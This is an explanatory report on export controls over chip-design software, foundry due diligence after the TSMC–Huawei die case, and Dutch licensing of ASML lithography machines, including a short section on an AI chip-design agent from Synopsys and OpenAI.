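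Paragraph 3D992.b covers ECAD software for combining several dies in one package, if it does floor planning (deciding where the main blocks go) and lets engineers design or simulate the dies and the package together. BIS's introduction to the rule describes a narrower category, software with complex three-dimensional floor plans and advanced simulation of signal loss and electromagnetic interference, but the list entry requires neither. Exports to China need a licence whoever the customer is. This could significantly affect AI chips, because their designers now routinely place processors beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory and divide large processors into several dies. Chinese designers short of advanced manufacturing capacity have another reason to use several dies, since smaller dies are easier to make without defects.

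ECCN 3D993 covers software that helps older lithography machines print finer patterns. A deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machine cannot print the densest layers of an advanced chip in one exposure, so foundries divide the pattern between several masks and expose the wafer several times, a technique called multipatterning. Paragraph b covers ECAD software designed or modified for multipatterning. Paragraph c covers computational lithography software that calculates corrections for DUV masks. BIS had already restricted such software for extreme-ultraviolet machines, and extended the control to DUV because the software could help a factory print features smaller than 40 nanometres and work out how to divide a pattern between masks. The fourth paragraph covers software that raises the hourly output of certain DUV machines by more than 1 percent.

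The licence requirement for 3D993 is much narrower than the one for 3D992. It applies to companies with footnote 5 on the Entity List, as does the requirement for the matching technology entry, 3E993. In December 2024 BIS gave that footnote to nine of the 140 organisations it added to the list, and to some it had listed earlier. BIS explained that the related equipment entry, 3B993, covers machines that factories also use to make less advanced chips, and that these machines didn't justify a licence requirement for a whole country. A vendor may still need a licence to supply 3D993 software to a Chinese customer without footnote 5 if that customer is designing an advanced chip to be made in China or runs a plant that produces such chips.

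### Tools that firms write for themselves

These entries apply to software whether or not anyone sells it. ECCN 3D001 covers software "specially designed" for developing chips that meet the 3A090 limits, which probably includes a simulator that Nvidia wrote to predict the speed of its next data-centre processor, but probably not a general Cadence simulator that customers also use for phone chips. Nvidia would need a licence to send its own program to its Shanghai office, even though the office could lawfully buy many commercial tools. Morrison Foerster notes that the November 2026 rule, which added five countries to the licence requirement for AI chips, also applies to related software.

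Nvidia also offers cuLitho, a set of programs that runs computational lithography on its processors. Versions designed for DUV masks appear to fit 3D993.c. ASML develops much of its lithography software in California, through a business it bought in 2007. A program that originates there stays subject to the EAR even when ASML ships it from the Netherlands.

TSMC's position is different because it wrote its own correction programs in Taiwan. They are mostly outside the EAR unless they contain enough controlled American code or TSMC brings a copy to its plant in Arizona. The wafer measurements TSMC uses to tune the programs are probably technology rather than software under the EAR, so a foundry exporting both would have to classify them separately.

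### The letters of May 2025

For about six weeks in 2025, BIS imposed much broader restrictions. On 23 May it wrote to Cadence requiring a licence for EDA software and technology classified under 3D991 and 3E991 whenever a party to the deal was in China or was a Chinese military end user anywhere. Siemens said that BIS had contacted it too, and Synopsys received its letter on 29 May. BIS cited an unacceptable risk that the Chinese military would use the software or obtain it through someone else, according to *BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach*, an alert by the law firm Kirkland based on the companies' statements.

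BIS calls this an "is informed" letter. The EAR allow BIS to tell a company individually that certain exports need a licence, even if no published rule requires one. The company has to comply as it would with any other licence requirement. BIS can issue a letter quickly because it doesn't have to publish a text or ask for comments, and it can withdraw one just as quickly. But a letter binds only the company that receives it, so a smaller American vendor that received no letter could lawfully have kept selling a comparable tool.

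BIS had traditionally used such letters for exports of specific items to specific customers or destinations. Kirkland calls the May letters a novel use because they treated all of China as a diversion risk, which meant exports to any Chinese customer required a licence. BIS had used a letter in a similar way in April 2025 to stop Nvidia selling its H20 chip to China and other arms-embargoed countries.

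Synopsys suspended its financial forecasts and told its staff in China to stop sales and services. Customers could keep using programs already installed on their own computers, but the vendors could not provide updates, patches or other services. This would have been an inconvenience at first, but if it had lasted, customers would have found it increasingly hard to prepare a design for a factory whose process design kit (PDK) kept changing.

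BIS withdrew the letters in early July as part of a trade deal in which China agreed to ease its restrictions on rare-earth exports. The three vendors then restored access. Kirkland had earlier described the letters as consistent with a broader use of export controls for leverage in the rare-earth talks. The deal did nothing to reduce the risk that the Chinese military would obtain the software, so either BIS had overstated that risk in May or the government accepted it in July in exchange for something it wanted more.

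The vendors' behaviour is relevant to the critics' view that firms need no compulsion. All three had been selling to China before the letters and resumed as soon as they could. They protected their own secrets by selling licensed copies of finished programs and keeping the source code. The restriction, however, concerned what Chinese customers could design with the software, and those designs do not harm a vendor commercially unless the customer becomes a competitor.

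### Why design software is easier to police

Pirated copies of advanced chip design software are harder to keep using than pirated office programs because the software has to keep up with changes at the foundry. The foundry revises its process design kit (PDK) as its process changes, and generally supports only the latest version. According to Richardson and Aarne, PDK updates also check whether the customer has a valid software licence, so a designer with a pirated tool risks being caught if they update and producing a design that no longer fits the process if they don't. Drawing on the accounts of four Chinese writers, they estimate that foundries update their PDKs about once a month on average, with intervals ranging from a few weeks to three months. Updates are more frequent for advanced processes.

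The evidence for this is thin, since it comes largely from Chinese writers on the internet, and piracy does happen. Richardson and Aarne mention that the Chinese company InnoGrit hacked Synopsys licence keys. They estimate that pirates without a company's resources can get no further than 28-nanometre designs, but think a company as large as Huawei might get further.

A more serious problem is that the check works only if the foundry is willing to enforce it. TSMC has close relations with the vendors and would lose a great deal by accepting designs made with stolen tools. A Chinese foundry making chips for Huawei has much less reason to turn away a customer, and may have patriotic and commercial reasons to help. PDK checks are therefore likely to be weakest for chips made in China, the chips the December 2024 clause is about.

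Huawei obtained a 7-nanometre phone chip in 2023, four years after BIS put it on the Entity List. Richardson and Aarne consider how it could have designed the chip with American software. They think hacking is the least likely explanation, because Huawei sells abroad and vendors could sue it there. A source passed on a rumour that Huawei had signed a multi-year contract before new controls took effect in 2022. Richardson and Aarne think Huawei most likely used shell companies or other intermediaries, since a new company can appear within days and BIS may take years to stop it. These explanations are partly conjecture, and the article does not identify any intermediary that supplied the tools for this chip.

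BIS has tried to make such arrangements easier to spot. The December 2024 rule tells exporters to investigate warning signs that include a new customer whose managers or leading engineers overlap with those of a listed company, and one that asks for a product or service originally tailored to a customer now on the list. An EDA vendor often knows the engineers who use its tools, so it might well notice either sign, but it loses a sale if it does.

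### Cadence and the military university

Cadence's sales to China's National University of Defense Technology show that a vendor's own employees can help a restricted customer evade export controls. BIS had put the university on the Entity List partly over supercomputers thought to support nuclear weapons simulations. On 28 July 2025, the Justice Department announced that Cadence had agreed to plead guilty over the sales, which it said had gone through a customer called Central South CAD Center, an alias for the university. Employees of Cadence's Chinese subsidiary knew who the customer was and concealed it from colleagues, including export compliance staff. Cadence also transferred tools without a licence to Phytium, a chip company closely connected with the university.

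The sales came to about $45 million. Cadence agreed to pay more than $140 million in combined criminal and civil penalties, which was roughly three times the value of the sales and about 3 percent of its 2024 revenue.

Cadence makes money by selling copies of its programs, so protecting its secrets gave it no reason to refuse the university. The export rules did give it a reason, but it sold to the university for about five years anyway. The investigation eventually led to a penalty, but only long after the university had received the tools.

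### Selling access through the cloud

Some analysts have proposed that vendors let customers run chip design software only on remote servers. The vendor would check each customer's identity before opening an account and could watch for signs of misuse, such as several companies sharing a licence or heavy use from China by a customer supposedly based elsewhere. It could also close an account immediately, without waiting for a licence key to expire. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens all offer cloud versions, but they also supply software that customers install themselves.

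Richardson and Aarne favour the idea mainly for GAAFET tools. A semiconductor expert told them that customers could still use false documents, disguise their location or buy through intermediaries, so a vendor would also need to inspect premises. They thought the burden would be small because only Samsung then had a working GAAFET process, and it had few customers. That argument is weaker now that TSMC uses GAAFETs in its 2-nanometre process and many more companies design for them.

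Selling the software only through the cloud would create other problems. Chip designers would have to keep their most valuable files on servers that someone else controls, which companies like Nvidia would probably resist. BIS has generally treated running a program remotely as a service, not an export of the program, so a cloud-only requirement could weaken the present controls unless BIS also restricted access. Identity checks would also depend on the people who carry them out. In the Cadence case, staff who knew the customer's identity hid it from the compliance department, and a cloud account in the name of Central South CAD Center might have passed the same checks.

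### What Chinese companies can replace

Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens have roughly three quarters of the world market for EDA software. China accounted for about 16 percent of Synopsys's revenue and about 12 percent of Cadence's in their 2024 financial years, or around $1.5 billion in total. Empyrean, the leading Chinese vendor, has grown quickly but had total revenue of only about 1.2 billion yuan ($170 million) that year.

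Empyrean's revenue is a poor guide to what its products can do, and the available evidence on their capabilities is older. When Richardson and Aarne wrote, Empyrean sold a full set of tools for 28-nanometre chips, which Cadence had offered for thirteen years. In March 2023 Huawei said that it and its Chinese partners had developed tools for chips of 14 nanometres and above. Neither set of tools would be enough for the 7-nanometre processes in which Chinese companies make AI chips. A designer can use Chinese programs for some steps and American programs for others, so the effect of the restrictions depends on how many steps still have no Chinese substitute. Tools that check the timing and manufacturability of a very large digital design are among the hardest to replace, because foundries have spent years testing their processes against the established tools.

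In *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Reinsch and Junusova report a slow decline in the American share of the market for chip design and EDA tools. They warn that American vendors could lose an important source of income as China and others improve their own tools. Industry paid for the study. CSIS lists the equipment makers Applied Materials and Onto Innovation and the design software association SEMI ESDA as supporters, and a warning about lost sales suits them. But Reinsch and Junusova also judge that shortages of skilled workers and weak enforcement threaten American economic security more than Chinese efforts to replace American tools do. The opposite finding would have better supported vendors' case against controls.

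It is difficult to measure how much the controls have slowed Chinese chip design. Many observers considered the restrictions on ZTE and Huawei very effective, but Richardson and Aarne point out that the United States had never restricted design software without also restricting hardware. Huawei lost access to TSMC's factories as well as to new EDA licences, and losing the factories alone would have done great damage. Richardson and Aarne attribute most of the restrictions' effect to the hardware controls.

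The restrictions imposed by the May 2025 letters came closer to a separate test, but they lasted only six weeks. Synopsys reported weak sales of IP cores for the quarter in which they applied, and attributed this partly to the restrictions, which it said had disrupted new design projects in China. This is evidence that the restrictions reduced Synopsys's sales, but it doesn't show whether the Chinese projects stopped, waited or continued with other suppliers. Customers who had considered Chinese tools before May 2025 had more reason to consider them afterwards.

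### AI models that use the tools

AI may change which part of the design process is scarce. On 30 September 2026, Synopsys announced a multi-year agreement with OpenAI to develop a model called GPT-Synopsys (Synopsys, 2026). Engineers will give the model a goal, such as lower power use, and it will run Synopsys's programs, interpret the results, change the design and try again. *AI加速晶片開發* (林, 2026) reports that the model is meant to cover the work from circuit code to the placement of billions of transistors. OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman expects it to save weeks or months on a design.

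OpenAI will pay Synopsys a fee to train the model to use Synopsys's tools, and the two companies will share the revenue. The model will run on OpenAI's computers. Synopsys's conventional software will still check every result before engineers approve it, because a language model's prediction that a circuit works can't replace the calculations needed to verify it. The companies have promised to encrypt customers' data and not to train on it.

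Export controls can still apply to that final check, because a Chinese designer with an equally good AI model would need trusted software to verify the chip. The existing rules cover that software whether a person or a model operates it. It is less clear how the rules apply to the model itself. The November 2026 rule removed the list entry that the AI Diffusion Rule had created for the weights of advanced AI models (the numbers a model learns in training). Weights trained to design GAAFET chips might conceivably count as software under 3D006, but BIS wrote that entry in 2022 with conventional programs in mind, and "specially designed" would be no easier to apply to a model that also has other uses.

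Synopsys's chief product management officer, Ravi Subramanian, told Nikkei Asia that the company was exploring partnerships with Chinese AI labs to build design tools for the Chinese market, according to IT之家's *新思科技拟寻求与中国AI实验室合作，在华加速芯片设计* (2026). He said that designers increasingly have to finish a chip within a year and that the number of projects keeps growing. Synopsys expects its revenue to rise by 15 percent to $11.15 billion in its 2027 financial year.

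A partnership between Synopsys and a Chinese lab could be lawful if Synopsys avoided restricted customers, controlled programs and advanced chips destined for Chinese factories. A model that only sends commands to Synopsys's software would leave customers dependent on Synopsys. If the lab also received detailed records of how expert engineers use the tools, it could gain knowledge that Chinese EDA vendors have found hard to acquire. Synopsys would have a commercial reason to withhold those records, but not to stop the lab's customers from designing better AI chips, because it would be selling faster design.

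## Controlling a design at the factory that makes it

Better design software helps a Chinese company only if it can get its designs made, and very few foundries can make AI chips. TSMC made more than 90 percent of the world's advanced chips in 2023, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. By controlling what these foundries deliver, a government can limit the use of a design no matter who holds it.

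Controls at the factory cover designs that controls on technical data miss. Export licensing can't recover a stolen H100 layout file, but the file works only with TSMC's process, and TSMC is very unlikely to make Nvidia's chip for an unknown customer. If engineers in Shanghai design an AI chip themselves, the design may contain no American technology to control, but they still need a factory to make the chip.

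### How American law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

If a company in Shanghai designs a data-centre chip with a TPP of 6,000 and orders it from TSMC, TSMC needs a US licence to deliver it, even though neither company is American.

The foreign direct product rule applies to a chip made by TSMC because TSMC's factories depend on etching, deposition and inspection machines from the American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. The rule applies regardless of the American share of the chip's value.

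The rule's version for AI chips covers chips that meet the limits in 3A090, and this chip's TPP of 6,000 is above the threshold of 4,800. Because this version applies to every destination, the chip is subject to the EAR.

Whether TSMC needs a licence depends on where the chip is going and who owns the buyer. In this case it does, because China is in Country Group D:5. If a German company with no Chinese parent had designed the same chip, the chip would still be subject to the EAR, but TSMC could deliver it to Germany without a licence.

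BIS has also written versions of the rule for named buyers. In October 2023 it put 13 Chinese organisations involved in AI chip design on the Entity List, under a designation that extends the licence requirement to chips made for them abroad. It also gave foundries warning signs to help them recognise restricted designs, as the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explained in *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*.

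These controls work only if the foundry knows how powerful the chip is and who will receive it. In 2024 it emerged that TSMC had made many chips without knowing either.

### The dies in Huawei's processors

TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020, after BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to chips made for Huawei. In October 2024 the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B, one of Huawei's AI processors, and found a die that TSMC had made. Reuters reported that the die matched chips ordered by Sophgo, a Chinese designer linked to the bitcoin-mining machine maker Bitmain. TSMC notified the US government and stopped shipments to Sophgo. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei.

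Estimates of the quantity vary widely. CSIS puts it at more than 2 million chips, which Huawei allegedly obtained through front companies. Within days of the discovery, Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024) wrote of thousands of wafers in *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, published by the research firm SemiAnalysis, and considered this small compared with what Huawei was getting from Chinese factories. A wafer holds roughly a hundred dies of this size, so 2 million would take about 20,000 wafers even if every die worked. If the CSIS figure is right, TSMC was a major source of Huawei's AI chips, possibly as important as its Chinese supplier. Huawei's later Ascend 910C combines two such dies, so 2 million would make a million processors, before losses in packaging.

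In November 2024, BIS sent TSMC an "is informed" letter that stopped deliveries of AI chips made at 7 nanometres or below to Chinese customers, according to Reuters. In January 2025, BIS added 16 companies in China and Singapore, including Sophgo, to the Entity List. In April 2025, Reuters reported that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more.

TSMC had the layout file for every die it made for Sophgo but didn't see what the dies were. BIS (2025) gave two explanations when it changed the rules for foundries. It is difficult to work out a chip's performance from its design file, and a foundry's contract with the designer may forbid it to try. Such confidentiality clauses protect designers' secrets, but they could also keep a foundry from learning that it was working for Huawei.

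BIS's guidance hadn't helped much either. One of its warning signs for foundries was a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory used with AI chips. But chips with fewer transistors can exceed the limits in 3A090. A customer could also order a die with just under 50 billion transistors and have another company package it with others after it left the foundry's control.

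TSMC lost no secrets of its own in this case, and that matters for the larger argument about self-interest. It sold manufacturing, which is its business, and a customer who lies about a chip's destination pays the same price as one who tells the truth. TSMC had reason to fear an American penalty, but only because of the export rules.

### The presumption of January 2025

The new foundry rule, which took effect on 16 January 2025, covers logic chips made on a process of 16/14 nanometres or finer, or with non-planar transistors. When a foundry or packaging company exports such a chip, BIS presumes that it is a 3A090.a chip designed or marketed for data centres, even if it is meant for a camera or a phone. As ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures for Front-End Fabricators* points out, presuming that the chip is for data centres also rules out the exemption for weaker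 chips meant for other uses.

This rule requires a foundry to have evidence that a chip is not restricted, rather than look for signs that it is, as it had to before. The foundry can get this evidence in three ways.

The foundry can rely on the designer's statement of the chip's performance if BIS trusts the designer. BIS and other agencies vet each "approved" designer and maintain a list of them. The first list had 33 names, including Nvidia, Apple, MediaTek, Boeing and the payments company Block. "Authorized" designers qualify without being listed if they have their headquarters in Taiwan or in a country in Group A:1 or A:5, which contain most close American partners, and if neither they nor their ultimate parent is located in Macau or a D:5 country.

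An authorized designer must also give the foundry information about itself, which the foundry sends to BIS every quarter with the names and quantities of the chips. The foundry must complete a questionnaire about the customer, including questions about whether anyone seems to be overpaying and whether the final destination is a freight forwarder.

Authorized status is meant to be temporary. BIS planned to restrict it starting 13 April 2026, but its *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to 31 December 2026. After that, a designer can hold the status for only 180 days from the day it applies for approval.

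If BIS has neither approved nor authorized the designer, a foundry can package the chip itself, outside Macau and the D:5 countries, and certify that the package contains fewer than 30 billion transistors. For packages without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. The foundry multiplies the area of each die by the number of transistors that the process can fit into a square millimetre, then adds up the dies, rather than counting transistors in the design file. On a process that fits 100 million per square millimetre, the 30 billion limit therefore keeps the package under 300 square millimetres of silicon. BIS chose this measure because a foundry can check it without the customer's help.

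The remaining option is for an outside company to package the chip and certify the same count. That company must be on another BIS list, which initially had 24 companies, including ASE, Amkor and Samsung.

The transistor limit is a rough test. The H100 has 80 billion transistors, so a chip a quarter the size of an H100 would have about 20 billion, well under the limit. Its TPP would still be nearly 4,000 and its performance density about 19, which would make it a 3A090.a chip if it were designed for data centres. BIS considers it very unlikely that a chip below the limit is an advanced AI chip, which may be true of the chips that honest customers order. A foundry that knows a chip meets the 3A090.a thresholds must still treat it as a 3A090.a chip, but the rule exists because foundries often don't know.

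### What the November 2026 rule closed

On 19 November 2026 BIS removed the two transistor-count options for some designers. These companies can now rebut the presumption only through approved or authorized status, regardless of how small their chips are or who packages them. The change affects designers that are located in certain places or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters there. The Korean trade newspaper ETNews (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다*, lists these places as Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, plus Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil.

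None of the five added countries is in Group A:1 or A:5, so an independent designer there can't be authorized and has to seek approval instead. Designers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country can't get approval. BIS excluded them in 2025 because they might come under heavy pressure to give foundries false information.

| Designer | Ways to rebut the presumption before 19 November 2026 | Ways since then |
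|---|---|---|
| Approved company, such as Nvidia | Its own statement; transistor count | No change for a designer outside the affected locations |
| Unlisted company from Taiwan or a partner country outside the affected groups | Authorized status; approval; transistor count | The same, but authorized status is limited to 180 days for applicants after 31 December |
| Independent company in one of the five added countries | Approval; transistor count | Approval |
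| Company in one of the five with a Chinese parent | Transistor count | None |
| Company in China | Transistor count | None |

The last row could affect far more than AI chips. In 2025 Xiaomi announced a phone processor with 19 billion transistors, which TSMC makes on a 3-nanometre process. Under the 2025 rule, TSMC or a listed packager could remove the presumption by certifying the transistor count. If BIS applies the new rule as written, TSMC needs a licence to send such a chip to its Chinese designer, because it now legally counts as a data-centre processor.

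The easier review policy that BIS introduced for some AI chips in January 2026 would probably not help Xiaomi, because it covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States at that time. The exporter must also certify that making the chips for China won't take foundry capacity away from American customers, according to BIS.

ETNews describes the target as Chinese investors who set up shell companies in Southeast Asia, divide an AI chip into pieces below the transistor limit and order them from Korean or Taiwanese foundries. The 2025 rule already covered part of this because its limit applied to the whole package. But a buyer could have wired many packaged chips together on a board, and the quarter-sized H100 example shows that each could have been quite powerful.

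The change also affects small designers with no such plans. ETNews reports that they were the main users of the transistor-count options because they lacked approved status, and it expects Samsung's foundry business and Korean packaging companies to suffer. BIS can extend the licence requirement for AI chips to more countries if the Commerce Secretary designates them. Morrison Foerster notes that companies have until 19 January 2027 to comment on the rule.

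### A start-up in Penang

A hypothetical start-up in Penang, Malaysia, designs a chip for cameras that inspect goods on production lines, and TSMC makes it on a 7-nanometre process. Its die measures 120 square millimetres. The chip performs 50 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 400. That is a quarter of the lowest TPP that 3A090.a or 3A090.b covers.

In October 2026 the presumption already applied to this chip because of the process used to make it. The start-up was not on the approved list and couldn't be authorized from Malaysia. TSMC therefore packaged the chip in Taiwan and estimated that it had 10.8 billion transistors, at 90 million per square millimetre. This allowed TSMC to certify that the chip had fewer than 30 billion and send the chips to Penang without a licence. If TSMC had skipped this step, the worldwide licence requirement would have covered Malaysia,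 but BIS was not enforcing it.

An identical order in December 2026 needs a licence. TSMC can still calculate that the chip has 10.8 billion transistors, but because the designer is in Malaysia, that count no longer overcomes the presumption that the chip falls under 3A090.a. Chips in that category now need a licence to go to Malaysia, so the start-up's camera chip is treated the same as a data-centre processor with forty times its computing power.

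The start-up could apply for approval, but it would have to disclose its owners, describe its products and agree to let BIS inspect its premises. It is not entirely clear that BIS wants applications from companies like this one. When BIS introduced the list, it described applicants as designers planning to make 3A090.a chips, which this company does not plan to do. But the eligibility conditions are broader and require only that a company has designed chips or credibly plans to.

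The result also depends on who owns the start-up. If an American company owned it, TSMC could deliver the chips without a licence and report the transaction, but if a Chinese company owned it, TSMC would need a licence and the start-up couldn't apply for approval. Before November, the transistor count would have been enough for the Chinese-owned company too, as long as it wasn't on the Entity List. BIS set out to change that, but the change also burdens the independent Malaysian firm.

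### Chinese factories and the tighter constraint

None of these rules prevents a Chinese designer from using a Chinese foundry. SMIC, the largest, makes chips on a process it calls N+2, roughly equivalent to TSMC's 7-nanometre process. Patel and colleagues reported in 2024 that Huawei had run tens of thousands of wafers for its AI processors through N+2 and its successor, N+3.

The foreign direct product rule legally covers these chips too, because SMIC also uses American machines, but BIS has no practical way to make SMIC apply for a licence. BIS has instead put pressure on buyers, warning in May 2025 that anyone who used Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C or 910D without authorisation risked breaking American law, since Huawei had probably developed or produced the chips in violation of the EAR. The warning may discourage companies outside China, but probably not Huawei's customers in China.

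SMIC is well behind TSMC, though. Patel and colleagues put the gap in advanced logic at about five years, because N+2 chips appeared in 2023 and TSMC's 7-nanometre process dates from 2018. They also reported rumours of poor yields on SMIC's large AI dies, and judged that its advanced factories would not be viable without subsidies. The rumours are weak evidence, and the comparison is two years old. In December 2025 TechInsights found a Huawei phone chip made on N+3 and concluded that N+3 improved on N+2 but was still clearly less dense than the 5-nanometre processes TSMC and Samsung introduced in 2020.

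This gap makes a stolen design less useful. Nvidia's A100, which TSMC made at 7 nanometres, fits about 66 million transistors into a square millimetre. At that density, the H100's 80 billion transistors would take up about 1,220 square millimetres, but a lithography machine can expose only about 858 at a time. SMIC's customer would therefore have to divide the chip into at least two dies, redesign the connections between them and accept a product that uses more power. Its engineers could not reproduce the H100 from the stolen files, but they would still learn a lot about how Nvidia arranges the arithmetic units and moves data between them.

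Huawei's history suggests that manufacturing has been a tighter constraint for China than design. The original Ascend 910, which Huawei launched in 2019 and TSMC made, could perform 256 trillion 16-bit operations per second, about twice as many as Nvidia's V100, the leading AI processor of the time. Huawei then lost access to TSMC but kept its designers. Dies from TSMC later turned up in Huawei's processors even though SMIC could already make 7-nanometre chips, which suggests that SMIC couldn't supply enough of them or couldn't make them as well. In June 2025 the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. At two dies each, those chips would need 400,000 dies, a fifth of the 2 million that CSIS attributes to TSMC. Kessler had an interest in showing that the controls worked, so Huawei's true capacity may have been higher.

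The case for controlling designs at the factory has limits. Huawei designed the Ascend 910 with American EDA software, and success at 7 nanometres doesn't show that a Chinese team could design for 2 nanometres. AI processors also need high-bandwidth memory, which BIS restricted in December 2024. It is in short supply too, and the shortage could limit Huawei's output even if SMIC made more logic dies. This is also a manufacturing problem, but access to TSMC would not solve it. Even so, as AI models do more chip design, manufacturing capacity is likely to become scarcer than design ability.

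If so, TSMC's process recipes would be more useful to China than Nvidia's layouts. But American controls on technical data cover the recipes less fully than the layouts, and TSMC developed the recipes in Taiwan. Keeping the recipes from SMIC therefore depends largely on Taiwanese law and on TSMC.

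## Dutch and Taiwanese rules on ASML and TSMC

ASML builds its machines in the Netherlands and TSMC developed its processes in Taiwan, so each company is subject first to its own government's rules. American law applies to them only where there is a link to the United States, such as an American component. The Dutch government licenses exports of machines and the software and data that go with them. Taiwan relies more on punishing people who steal secrets and limiting where TSMC may use its newest processes.

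### Which ASML machines need a Dutch licence

Besides its EUV machines, ASML makes deep-ultraviolet machines that can print advanced chips through multipatterning. The best of these are immersion machines, which hold a film of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image.

EUV machines are on the European Union's common list of dual-use goods, so ASML needs a licence to send one to China. The Dutch government has blocked such exports since 2019, according to *The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres, American Enterprise Institute, 2026).

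Immersion machines escaped the EU list because of the way it calculates the smallest feature a machine can print:

smallest feature = K × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The EU list covers machines that can print features of 45 nanometres or less. It calculates feature size by multiplying the wavelength of the light by a constant, K, and dividing by the numerical aperture. K reflects how much detail a factory can get out of the optics, and the numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the lens can gather. ASML's immersion machines use light of 193 nanometres and have an aperture of 1.35. The EU list sets K at 0.35, which gives 50 nanometres and puts the machines above the threshold. The Dutch government wrote its own regulation with K at 0.25, the physical limit for a single exposure. This gives about 36 nanometres for the same machines, which is within the threshold.

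The Dutch regulation on advanced semiconductor production equipment, *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), was published in the Staatscourant, the government gazette, and took effect on 1 September 2023. It lets the government attach conditions to a licence and withdraw it later for reasons of foreign or security policy, so ASML can't treat a licence as permanent.

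Under the regulation, whether a machine needs a licence also depends on its overlay, which is how accurately it aligns one layer with the layer below. At first the regulation covered immersion machines with an overlay of 1.5 nanometres or less, meaning ASML's NXT:2000i and newer models. In September 2024 the government raised the limit to 2.4 nanometres, which brought in the older 1970i and 1980i. The Dutch government's *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024) describes the measure as a case-by-case licence requirement, not an export ban.

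Since then the list has grown beyond lithography. From 1 April 2025 it included some measuring and inspection equipment, which the Dutch government described as a very limited number of goods and technologies (*Klever*, 2025). The government replaced the whole list again in November 2025.

### How EU law fits in

EU countries share a control list, but each issues its own licences and may control additional goods for public security. In a March 2023 letter to parliament, the Dutch government said it would propose international controls on chipmaking equipment while also taking national and European steps. The obvious forum for international controls was the Wassenaar Arrangement, but its decisions need consensus, so Russia, a member, could block them.

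Some national controls have since moved to the European level. When the Dutch government replaced its equipment list in 2025, it also withdrew a separate regulation containing other national controls. Licences granted under that regulation before 15 November continued under the EU's dual-use regulation, according to Staatscourant (2025). The equipment regulation stayed in force because the EU list didn't cover everything on it.

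The law firm Baker McKenzie (2023) notes that the Dutch requirement applies only to exports that leave the EU. This is a weakness of national controls inside a single market. ASML can send an immersion machine to a factory in Germany without a licence, and if the German owner later wants to sell it to China, the German authorities decide. EU law allows them to apply the Dutch list, but they have to notify the exporter first. A secret detour through another EU country seems unlikely for a machine this large with a service history known to ASML, but it would be easier with a technical file.

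### Software, technical data and servicing

The Dutch controls also cover software and technical data. The application form from Belastingdienst, the Dutch tax and customs service, covers listed machines and related software or technology. Exporters can also use it to ask in advance how the government would view a sale. In January 2025 the government added the Strategic Services Act, which covers matters such as electronic transfers of software and technology, as a legal basis for the regulation (*Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp*, Staatscourant, 2025).

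ASML needs a licence to email drawings for a listed machine from its headquarters in Veldhoven to Shanghai. It can show the same drawings to a Chinese engineer in Veldhoven without one, because EU law has no equivalent of the American deemed export rule. Taking a copy back to China counts as an export, but the licensing rules do very little to stop the engineer from returning with the knowledge in memory and starting work for a competitor.

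Spare parts are a separate source of leverage because ASML's Chinese customers need them for machines they already own. In August 2024 Bloomberg reported on possible Dutch curbs on ASML's business in China, and members of parliament asked whether the government would let licences for spare parts expire. The trade minister replied in general terms that export control keeps strategically valuable goods and technology from undesirable uses (Klever, 2024). In another set of answers to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the government stressed that the measures apply to products rather than to particular companies.

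It is less clear whether the rules cover the work of an engineer who visits a Chinese plant to recalibrate a machine. In 2026 the Dutch government told parliament that the MATCH Act, an American bill on chipmaking equipment, could introduce a licence requirement for maintenance, even for machines already delivered. This suggests that ASML can now do much of this work without a licence as long as it brings no controlled parts, software or data.

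### The American equipment rule and its exemption

The United States has threatened to apply its own export rules abroad to get allied governments to adopt controls. In October 2023 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended American law to ASML's 1970i and 1980i lithography machines if they contained any controlled American content and were going to an advanced Chinese chip plant. BIS exempted exports from countries that controlled the same machines themselves. When the Netherlands adopted such controls in September 2024, ASML went back to applying to the Dutch government for export licenses.

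BIS used the same method more widely in December 2024. Its foreign direct product rule for chipmaking equipment covers specified machines going to Macau or a D:5 country. A machine can fall under the rule because it contains a chip made with American technology, and almost every modern machine does. A second version covers a longer list of equipment for companies designated with footnote 5 on the Entity List.

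These rules would otherwise give BIS authority over most of ASML's sales to China, but BIS exempted exports from more than 30 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan. It did not exempt exports from South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore or Malaysia. A toolmaker with a factory in Malaysia may therefore need an American licence for a machine that a competitor could ship from Japan under Japanese law alone.

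ASML is still subject to American law in other ways. The light sources and spare parts it makes in San Diego are American goods, despite the exemption for Dutch exports. In October 2022 BIS also barred Americans from supporting advanced Chinese chip plants without a licence, and ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers in China. A year later BIS exempted most Americans working for companies headquartered in close partner countries.

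### The immersion machines already in China

American critics argue that the allied controls came too late and still cover too little. Fedasiuk and Torres report that Chinese customers accounted for 70 percent of ASML's immersion machine sales in 2024. ASML shipped 129 of these machines worldwide that year, so by their estimate about 90 went to China, at a cost of $5 billion to $7 billion. They estimate that China has several hundred deep-ultraviolet machines in total. They argue that Chinese foundries used these legally shipped machines, with multipatterning, to make 7-nanometre chips that they were not supposed to be able to produce.

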